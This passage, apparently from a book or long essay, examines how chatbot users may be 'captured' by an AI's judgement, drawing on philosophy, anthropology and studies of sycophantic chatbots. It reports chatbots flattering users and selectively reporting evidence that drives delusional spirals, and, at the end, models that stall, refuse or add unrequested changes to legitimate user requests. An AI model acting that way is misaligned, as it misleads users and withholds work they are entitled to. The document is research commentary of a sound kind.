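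Roxanne could have checked the gauge with a dipstick, but Titelbaum notes that philosophers say very little about what makes such a check independent. The philosopher Stewart Cohen describes a similar problem for the senses in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010). We seem to need grounds for thinking our senses reliable before we trust what we see, but we could hardly get those grounds without looking. We are all in Roxanne's position with regard to perception as a whole, so circularity can't be the whole trouble with capture. The woman's problem is more ordinary, since she has independent checks, including the accountant and the bank statements, but lets the chatbot interpret them for her.

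### The poison oracle

In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard published a study of the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving a chicken a poison, *benge*, and taking their answer from its effect on the bird. In *The Stability Of Beliefs*, Polanyi (1952) retells how they coped with the oracle's failures. If it answered yes and then immediately no to the same question, they had eight kinds of explanation, including that someone had gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, or that the owners of the forest had spoiled the poison in anger. Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if somebody gave a bird the poison without first addressing it in the proper words. The Azande thought this a pointless waste of good poison. If the bird died, they would say its death proved that the poison had been bad.

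Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but had no other idiom in which to reason against them. *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* quotes more of the passage, in which he also credits them with ingenuity and "experimental keenness". His account may overstate how coherent their beliefs were. Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, contrasts it with recent studies of witchcraft, which emphasise uncertainty and disorder, and notes that anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's time were keen to show that other cultures were coherent. Even if simplified, his account helps to show how a set of beliefs could resist correction.

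Polanyi identified three features that keep such a system stable:

1. Circularity. Believers answer objections one at a time, and each answer relies on other beliefs that nobody is questioning at that moment.
2. A reserve of extra explanations. Polanyi calls this "epicyclical", after the additional circles that astronomers once used to make their theories fit the movements of the planets.
3. Suppressed nucleation. A rival view needs many facts to support it, but believers meet those facts singly and dismiss each one before it can join the others.

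The woman's beliefs about her partner are circular. When she learns that he covered the shortfalls, the chatbot explains this as a desire for control, and the evidence for that desire is that he excludes her. If she doubts that he meant to exclude her, his secrecy about the money serves as evidence of what he is like.

She also has a reserve of explanations, and it is better than the one the Azande inherited in one respect, because the chatbot can write a new explanation for whatever happened that afternoon. But her beliefs may be less stable than theirs. The Azande had neighbours who shared their beliefs and would have defended them, whereas a sycophantic chatbot might drop its whole account of her partner if she objected strongly enough.

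Suppressed nucleation fits her case least well, because she already had another way of seeing her partner before she opened the chat. She saw him as an old friend who was sometimes thoughtless, and her sister still talks about him that way. The surveyor with the theory about old churches is closer to the Azande. To see his distances as a coincidence, he would need to know roughly how many near-multiples of 1.7 kilometres occur by chance. Without that, the historian's remark about rebuilt churches seems to him an isolated quibble.

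Someone inside such a system may see its resilience as a strength. Polanyi quotes the writer and former communist Arthur Koestler, who recalled that the party had equipped his mind with "shock-absorbing buffers and elastic defences". Koestler wrote this after leaving the party. Polanyi thinks that while Koestler still believed, he would have taken the theory's power to explain everything as evidence that it was true.

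Polanyi thinks that science has this stability too, so stability isn't a sign of error either. For more than thirty years, chemists' measurements of common salt and other strong electrolytes in solution contradicted the accepted theory. They called the results anomalies and kept the theory until somebody worked out a better one. So when the woman explains away an awkward email, she may be doing what good scientists also do. But the chemists printed their anomalies in textbooks, where anyone could consider them together, while hers disappear as soon as the chatbot has explained them.

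### Forgetting, slow change and mistaken explanations

The phrase "a pattern of exclusion" came from the chatbot, as her conversation log would show, but by the eighth week she may remember it as her own. People often remember an idea better than where they got it. In *When Elaboration Leads to Appropriation* (2005), the psychologists Stark, Perfect and Newstead had people think up unusual uses for everyday objects in groups, then work on some of the ideas. A week later, participants were more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they had thought of ways to improve it. Imagining the idea vividly didn't have this effect. The experiment didn't involve chatbots, but the woman spends most evenings improving on the chatbot's ideas, so she could easily make the same mistake.

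Change can also be too slow to notice. Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, calls her version of this the "boiling frog problem", after the apparently untrue story that a frog will stay in a pot of water heated slowly enough. Her argument covers more than gradual shifts in belief. The factors she expects to erode people's autonomy together include unreliable and opaque answers, lost privacy, attachment to digital companions, and techniques that social media companies already use to hold attention.

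The simple version is enough to cause trouble for the woman. Suppose her trust in her partner starts at 70 out of 100 and falls by one point each evening. After sixty evenings it is 10, but no single evening's change was large enough to alarm her. The chatbot may have changed too. Schneider points out that evidence of a system's reliability doesn't automatically carry over after the company updates it, and that users may not know about the update. Even if the woman tested the chatbot carefully in the first week, she may be consulting a different model by the eighth.

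*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives reasons to doubt that she could work out what has influenced her by looking inward. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would.

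Critics have replied that position may have affected the shoppers' choices through something they could report. Someone who examines the pairs in order and finds no difference, for example, might settle on the last. The study therefore doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. But if the woman explains herself by looking for plausible causes, she will list her partner's behaviour and won't think of the warmth of the replies, or the fact that she happened to begin on a bad day.

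Knowing about this weakness may not help her much. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a "bias blind spot", in which people rated themselves as less prone than others to a range of biases. Even after the researchers explained that people tend to rate themselves too favourably, most of those who had done so insisted that their ratings were accurate. Pronin's later explanation is that we judge other people's bias by what they do but look for our own by introspection, which may not reveal it. The woman could therefore read about capture, recognise it in the surveyor, and decide that she was fine. Experiments are needed to find out how often chatbot users miss an influence on them.

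### Whether anyone could know they are free

These obstacles may seem to support the much stronger claim that, if captured people feel just as independent as everyone else, nobody could ever know that they are free of capture.

The argument resembles an old one about dreams, which says that a dreamer thinks he is awake, so nobody can be sure of being awake. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978) that a dreamer's inability to tell that he is dreaming doesn't show that someone awake can't tell that he is awake. Similarly, a very drunk man may be unable to tell that he is unfit to drive, but a woman who has drunk only water all evening can tell that she is fit to drive.

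The argument about capture has the same gap. Suppose another user remembers that the chatbot advised her to sell her van last month, that her mechanic disagreed, and that she kept the van because his reasons were better. She has evidence of her independence, even though a captured person might wrongly believe she had similar evidence, just as the sober woman has evidence of her sobriety even though drunk people feel sober.

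Williams's point only blocks an inference; it doesn't prove that any particular person is free, and it doesn't help someone who is already captured. Because capture comes in degrees, many people may be neither clearly free nor clearly captured, and may have good reason to be unsure. Unlike a dreamer, though, a captured person can still call the accountant, and the accountant's answer won't depend on how independent the caller feels.

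### Checks that might escape the circle

When her partner emails, the woman could write down what she thinks he means and how sure she is before she asks the chatbot. After twenty emails, she might find that she and the chatbot disagreed about eight of them and that she adopted its view every time. Without the notes, she would probably have forgotten that she ever disagreed. But an excellent adviser would also have changed her mind, so the notes don't show that she was wrong to follow the chatbot. Her first impressions may not be independent by now either, because she may have already learned from the chatbot how to read her partner.

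Another check is to open a fresh session and describe the dispute as a stranger's. If she has turned off memory of past chats, the chatbot won't have her earlier complaints, and it will have less reason to side with her. She could also tell the story once as the woman and once as the partner. If the chatbot sides with the narrator both times, its verdict depended on who was telling the story. But she still writes the summary, and her wording can bias the answer. If she types that one partner "repeatedly excluded" the other, the stranger will sound wronged too, and if she signals that she finds the stranger tiresome, the chatbot may agree with that instead. Both sessions also rely on the same training and may make the same mistakes, so she should take disagreement between them more seriously than agreement.

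Asking a person who doesn't use the system comes closer to Roxanne's dipstick. The accountant has seen the books and has never read the chats. He may still be wrong, or too polite to tell her what he thinks, and if she gives him only her own account, he will judge her partner on the same selected facts the chatbot had. He is also less independent if he asks a chatbot her question before replying. She also has to give his answer weight, whatever it is. If she pastes it into the chat that evening, she is relying on the chatbot's judgement again.

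Finally, she could go without the chatbot for a few weeks and see whether she can still decide things. If she can't choose whether to have lunch with her partner, she has learned something important. Managing to choose would be weaker evidence, because she would still have the chatbot's phrase "a pattern of exclusion" in mind. Missing the chatbot wouldn't prove much, since people also miss newspapers and cigarettes. Nobody knows how long the break would have to be, and she may have to make her decision before it ends.

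These checks have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The notes can show whether she follows the chatbot, and the accountant can help her find out whether she should. The checks work best if she decides in advance what result would change her mind. Otherwise she can explain away each disappointing result, as the Azande explained away the oracle's contradictions, and the chatbot is very good at producing such explanations.

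### When other people make the diagnosis

Although capture is hard to notice from the inside, leaving the diagnosis to others too readily risks dismissing what the person says about her own situation. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) describe this problem in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, which is about people who see human qualities in AI systems rather than about capture. They accept that some of these people come to serious harm. But they object that companies, regulators and clinicians often presume that a user with a close relationship to a chatbot is confused, and then treat her own account of the relationship, including any disagreement, as a symptom.

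One of Bye and Kuhlmann's examples is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2026, which they report affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many users protested that the conversations had mattered to them and denied being confused about what they were talking to. Bye and Kuhlmann say critics treated these protests as evidence of dangerous dependence, and argue that this kind of treatment falls hardest on neurodivergent people, people in crisis and others whose ways of thinking or relating institutions already distrust.

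The objection is especially strong for capture, because the theory predicts that captured people will deny it. Polanyi describes a Soviet case against twelve Poles in which only one, the underground leader Stypulkowski, refused to confess. The prosecutors took his refusal as proof that the other confessions were genuine. A sister who treats every denial as confirmation reasons the same way, and has built a system as closed as the one she is worried about. Since free people also deny being captured, a denial should count for very little either way.

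Bye and Kuhlmann frame the issue as who is entitled to interpret a person's experience. She has a strong claim to say what the conversations mean to her. If she found them comforting, nobody else can correct her. Her claim to say what caused her to decide against her partner is weaker, because Nisbett and Wilson found people unreliable on that kind of question. But her sister can't see the cause either, and may be guessing at a plausible one. The sister may also have her own reasons for wanting the partnership to survive.

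Her sister therefore needs better evidence than their disagreement. She could suggest that the woman write down her view of the next three emails before opening the chat, then talk them over with the accountant without consulting the chatbot afterwards. If the woman does this easily, and sometimes changes her mind because of what he says, her sister should withdraw the diagnosis. If she can't, her sister has good reason to worry, but not yet a reason to take the decision away from her, because the woman may still be right about her partner and the firm is still hers.

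## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

The surveyor with the theory about old churches never worked out how many distances near a multiple of 1.7 kilometres he should expect by chance. Researchers can test whether a more careful man would have been safe by modelling an idealised user who never makes a mistake in weighing evidence.

The standard rule for weighing evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies your earlier odds on a claim by how many times as likely the new evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose the surveyor thinks the lost unit is as likely to have existed as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. He knows that three in five distances would fall near a multiple of the unit if it existed, and two in five if it didn't. A distance that fits is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the unit existed, so his odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60% confidence. A second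 fit makes them 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A distance that misses divides the odds by 1.5, so a fit and a miss cancel out.

### One round of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, put a user of this kind into a simulated conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, a true one (H=1) and a false one (H=0). Their own example is whether vaccines are safe. In the surveyor's case, H=1 means that the distances are a coincidence and H=0 means that the unit existed. Each round has four steps:

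1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to his current belief. If he is 70% confident in the unit, he speaks up for it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as two distances.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing the report that will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion he has just voiced, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
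4. The user updates his belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The number π therefore measures how sycophantic the chatbot is. The chatbot has no opinion about the unit and no plan to persuade anyone about it.

Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence and gave each piece of evidence a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the right answer. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became at least 99% confident in the false answer. These settings imply that reaching 99% takes twelve more reports for the false answer than against it, since eleven bring the user to about 98.9% and twelve to about 99.2%.

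| Chatbot | User who assumes it is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, may invent evidence | Spirals increase with π and reach 50% at π=1 | Far fewer; above the impartial baseline from π=0.1 to 0.5 |
| Sycophantic, reports only truths | Fewer than with inventions, but above the baseline from π=0.1 | Fewer than for the trusting user, but above the baseline from π=0.2 |
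| Invents evidence at random | Some spirals, but fewer than with sycophantic inventions | Generally fewer than with sycophantic inventions, except when π is 0.8 or more |

With an impartial chatbot, a user spirals only after a long run of misleading evidence, which by calculation happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. At π=1 the chatbot only returns the user's own opinion as evidence, so he is as likely to become sure of the false answer as of the true one. Chandra and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the opinion he voices first, but by calculation that opinion predicts the outcome only about three times in four.

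The chatbot that invents evidence at random helps to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of ordinary error. It is just as untruthful as the sycophantic chatbot, but its inventions don't depend on what the user has said, so they don't build on one another. It causes fewer spirals among trusting users, so some of the spirals with the sycophantic chatbot must come from the feedback between what the user says and how the chatbot replies.

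Chandra and colleagues put the sycophancy of real chatbots at roughly 50% to 70% on this scale, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. That may be too high for this purpose, because models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases in the same tests, which used medical and mathematical questions.

### When the chatbot reports only truths

Suppose the company stops the chatbot from inventing anything, so that it can only choose which of two true distances to mention. Even a large amount of this accurate evidence may never correct the surveyor. The following calculation, for π=1, shows why.

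There was no lost unit, so each distance has a 40% chance of fitting. If the surveyor has just spoken up for the unit, the chatbot reports a fit unless both distances miss. Both miss 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so he hears of a fit 64% of the time. If he has just voiced doubt, he hears of a fit only when both distances fit, which happens 16% of the time. When his confidence in the unit is q, his overall chance of hearing about a fit is

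0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

At 50% confidence the chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and the evidence tends to move him towards the truth. But once q passes about 0.71, the chance exceeds one half, and true statements alone tend to push him further into the error.

Three more fits than misses take him past the tipping point, to 77%. He then has a 57% chance of reaching 99%, compared with less than 3% with an impartial chatbot. From the start of the conversation, the chance is about 15%. At π=0.6, the tipping point rises to about 85%. Below roughly π=0.42 there is no tipping point, so any extra spirals come from runs of bad luck that the chatbot's choices have made more likely. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses mathematics from physics to describe a related pattern, in which a user's opinion can switch between two stable interpretations, one of them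 delusional.

### When the user knows about the flattery

The user in these calculations reasons perfectly, but he is falsely certain that the chatbot is impartial. He would not suspect otherwise even if it agreed with him a hundred times in a row. His results show how much damage one mistaken assumption can do, but the user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic is a better test of whether careful reasoning is enough to protect a user.

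This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. He notices how closely the reports follow his own remarks, and estimates the chatbot's sycophancy and the answer to his question together. On average, he learns to ignore a very sycophantic chatbot and stays near 50%, and he gradually learns the truth from a slightly sycophantic one. Some conversations still go wrong, most noticeably at moderate levels of sycophancy, because heavy sycophancy is easier to detect. A chatbot that reports only truths misleads him more often than one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention. They also mention that Allan Brooks and another user, Eugene Torres, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

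Chandra and colleagues compare this with *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economics paper in which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 defendants in 100 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without any evidence she acquits everyone, and with perfect evidence she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he can choose how to investigate. His best choice is a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. That makes 60 defendants, half of them guilty. The judge knows how he designed the test but still convicts all 60, because as far as she can tell, each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

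The example shows that people can be influenced by a strategy even when they know about it. But although the prosecutor's test changes the judge's verdicts, it doesn't make them less accurate. She makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases with the test, and without it she would have made 30 by acquitting the guilty defendants. The prosecutor also wants a particular verdict and commits himself to a test before seeing the result, whereas the chatbot favours neither answer and chooses what to say after seeing the evidence.

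A similar limit protects the informed user. If he starts at even odds and his picture of the chatbot is right, then when he is 99% sure of something, he will be wrong about 1% of the time. So, averaged over all the values of π he thought possible, he can reach 99% confidence in the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100. Trusting users spiralled in 44.5% of conversations at π=0.8, but informed users spiralled in fewer than 0.2% at any value of π he tried.

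That makes the informed user fairly safe. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". They are right if many people talk to chatbots the way the model describes. But this is a much weaker claim than the paper's title might suggest, because nearly all the large effects occur for the user who never considers that the chatbot might be flattering him.

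Konigsberg also argues that informed users harm other people even though they protect themselves. He had each simulated user talk to a friend for ten rounds after leaving the chatbot. At π=1, the friend ended up less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial, by 11.4 percentage points if the user was trusting and 9.8 points if the user was informed. He concludes that the informed user passes on a bias that is hard to spot. A simpler explanation is that the informed user has learned nothing from a useless source, so he has nothing to teach his friend. Someone who began at 50% and never opened a chatbot would give the friend equally uninformative reports. That person wouldn't be spreading a bias, but his friends would lose something if they had been counting on him as an independent source.

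### Growing surer without learning anything

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a related result about a different chatbot. When a user suggests a hypothesis, this chatbot produces examples of what one would expect to see if the hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most flattering report. The user takes the examples for a fair sample of the world.

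Suppose 1,000 surveyors all start at 50%, and their chatbots produce examples in this way, with fits and misses counting the same as before. After one reply, about 500 surveyors are at 60% and 500 are at 40%, so the average is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths show that the average stays where it began however long the conversations last, because the examples depend only on what the users already believed, so they contain no information about the churches. But each surveyor drifts towards certainty. If they had all started by giving the right answer a 30% chance, about 300 would end up sure of it and 700 sure of the wrong one.

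Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. They gave a guess and a confidence rating in each of three rounds, and between rounds a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Many people start with a guess such as "numbers going up by two". If the chatbot then shows them 8-10-12, the sequence fits both their guess and the actual rule, so it can't reveal the mistake.

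| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Nobody had told the chatbot in the last row to agree with people, but it affected them much as the deliberately confirming one did. The researchers told a fifth chatbot to make people feel intelligent, without specifying which sequences to show. Its discovery rate was 11.8%.

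The experiment shows a clear effect on confidence but a less certain one on discovery. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could have been due to chance, and the researchers hadn't planned the striking comparison between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot in advance. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave without giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones). The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that true examples can mislead people in practice, not only in a mathematical model, and it shows that people can feel they are making progress when the evidence selected for them is unhelpful.

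### One chatbot and many users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that simulated users can fail even when they have other sources of evidence, as the surveyor does. In its model, one AI system and many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking new, imperfect measurements of it. The system learns from what everyone believes, and everyone consults the system.

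The trouble is double counting. A person's belief enters the system's answer, and the person then takes that answer for independent confirmation. Qiu and colleagues write λ₁ for the weight that the system gives to each person and λ₂ for the weight that each person gives to the system, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. With N−1 people, the group almost surely never settles on the truth if

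(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

If there are 100 people and both weights are 0.1, the system counts one unit of confidence in each person as a tenth of a unit. That adds up to ten units across the 100 people, and each person takes back a tenth of the total, which is one unit. The confidence has returned at full strength without any new evidence. If both weights are 0.11, it returns as 1.21 units and grows almost sevenfold after ten trips round the loop. If both are 0.09, it returns as 0.81 units and fades with each trip. Above the threshold, early errors grow so fast that new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate, can never outweigh them.

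Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. They also leave open how far fact-checking, or abilities a system doesn't learn from its users, would counteract the loop.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this effect in about 838,000 real conversations with versions of ChatGPT. After three changes of version, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, however, variety rose among users of one of the two model families. They call the evidence preliminary. It is also indirect, because people can write about a narrower range of subjects without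 agreeing about them more.

### What the models leave out

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to people who rely on the chatbot as heavily as the ideal user does. Someone who stubbornly ignored the chatbot would be safer than the ideal user, despite reasoning less well.

Their chatbot is also simpler than a real one. It responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so a single doubt is enough to reverse its position. When the woman with the catering firm voiced a doubt, it had no such effect. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking. A version in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other explained the logs much better than one in which the user was the main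 driver. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which the simpler model leaves out. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is, and this makes spirals faster.

The simulated user's standards never change either. A distance that fits is worth a factor of 1.5 in every round. The woman supplied most of the facts in her conversations, and the chatbot supplied a way of interpreting them. By the fifth week, she was treating the money her partner had put into the firm as evidence against him. None of these models of belief includes a step in which the same evidence comes to support the opposite conclusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) makes the broader criticism that accounts of sycophancy mostly concern how chatbots strengthen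 particular beliefs.

These results differ most clearly from capture in how the simulated user would respond to correction. Suppose he has reached 99.2% confidence in the lost unit and then hears from an impartial historian. He would give each of the historian's reports exactly the weight he would have given it on the first day. A calculation from the original settings shows that about 60 reports would on average return him to even odds, and more would bring him to the truth. His conclusions have followed the chatbot's output, which is the first condition for capture. But he could still use an independent check, which Chandra and colleagues did not include in their model. The real surveyor did hear from a historian, and he took what the historian told him straight to the chatbot.

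## Experiments on how far people adopt a chatbot's judgement

The simulated users weighed every report they received, but real people can accept a chatbot's answer without weighing it. One way to test whether they do is to plant mistakes in the answers and count how many of the mistakes people accept.

### Puzzles with planted mistakes

Shaw and Nave did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, after registering their predictions. Participants tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

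Most participants had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Each participant could get both right and wrong answers, stated with equal confidence. Many people can solve these puzzles alone, so anyone who was checking the answers should have accepted far more of the right ones.

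The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was instructed to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was instructed to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows, for all three experiments, the share of the chatbot's answers that people adopted when they consulted it.

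| Experiment | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

In the earlier example, the difference was 80 points for Ana, who was careful, and zero for Ben, who accepted everything. Except in the last row, these participants look much more like Ben. (The negative figure may be due to chance, since the time limit had no statistically reliable effect on how selective people were.)

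Some of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway, because people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If people in the first experiment were equally good at the puzzles whether or not they opened the chat, then out of every 100 puzzles on which they consulted a misleading chatbot, they would have solved about 46 alone. The published figures imply that they solved only about 19, so by this rough calculation the chatbot led them to miss about 27 puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

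Shaw and Nave count every adoption of a chatbot's wrong answer as cognitive surrender. By that measure, people surrendered on 73.2% of the puzzles for which they consulted a misleading chatbot, across all three experiments. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle on another 19.7%, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong on the rest. The term "surrender" is slightly too strong for these data, because it is supposed to involve minimal scrutiny and the researchers counted only answers. Somebody who read the explanation closely and found it convincing would also count as surrendering, although their scrutiny would still have missed the error.

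Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, and it didn't fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as sure when the chatbot had misled them as when it had helped. Still, the answers they felt surest about were right somewhat more often.

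Shaw and Nave add that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually more accurate can be the best policy. Their results illustrate this. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles in the first experiment, averaging over both kinds of instruction, compared with 46% for people without it. Participants also had no reason to suspect the hidden instructions. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as adopting the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". That would be close to the third condition for capture, but the experiments' main measures were accuracy, confidence, and whether people used the chat and followed its answers, none of which shows whether people knew where their answers had come from.

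### Who rejected the wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about three and a half times the odds of adopting a wrong answer as someone with average trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt one in the first experiment, but not in the second. Across all three experiments combined, people with higher intelligence scores and people who liked effortful thinking more were better at resisting wrong answers. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to enjoy thinking would protect them.

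Others avoided the wrong answers by not asking the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and they did about as well as people do without a chatbot. Most of them never had to reject a bad answer, so their results don't show how well they would have judged one.

The 30-second limit lowered accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The chatbot could therefore more than offset the effect of the time limit or leave people far worse off than answering on their own, and they had little time to check whether it was right.

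Reward and feedback made the largest difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants who received neither reward nor feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart.

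This result matters for capture because the feedback came from the researchers and so was an independent check on the chatbot. Participants let it count against the chatbot, which a captured person would not have done. They still followed most of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money. But they could still correct the chatbot once somebody told them it was failing, whereas the woman with the catering firm has no one to tell her each evening whether her conclusions are right.

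### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied questions more like hers. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Eleven AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases on average.

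The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma adapted from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a live chatbot set up either to endorse them or not to. The article's main text doesn't name the model, but the endorsing version affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems did.

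Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In the imagined conflicts, people who read the endorsing reply rated themselves between 1.5 and 2 points more in the right than people who read the critical one. In the live chats, people who received endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who received criticism. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

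Labelling a reply as AI-written may do little to reduce its influence. In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those told it came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but its endorsement shifted their judgement about as much as it did for the other group.

These differences are harder to interpret than the puzzle results because the experiments had no neutral comparison. The researchers found that people often took a "neutral" reply as approval. The one-point difference therefore combines the effect of endorsement on one group with the effect of criticism on the other, and the second group may have adopted the chatbot's judgement just as readily as the first. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Someone who weighed such a one-sided reply sensibly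 might still become surer of being right, through ordinary persuasion by selected reasons. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer.

The word "dependence" in the title is based on what people said after one conversation or one reply. Participants who received endorsement rated the replies as better, trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. This suggests how a habit might start, but it does not show that people became unable to do without the chatbot. Participants also often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. This is closer to capture, because a user who takes the chatbot for a neutral party may think she has already checked her view independently.

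### When the user changes her mind

Suppose in the seventh week the woman decides to stay in the firm after all, and asks the chatbot to write her partner a note saying so. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with her new decision. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the assistant's picture of the user, built up in earlier exchanges, overrides her current request. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in.

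To see whether current models do this, Yang had each of six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about his decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a letter or an announcement that went against the direction of the conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, usually because it first asked him to explain or reconsider. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote it 44 times, but in 29 of those it made changes he hadn't requested, mostly by adding apologies or conciliatory language. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation and fulfilled all of them, so the resistance came from the earlier conversation rather than from an objection to the request itself.

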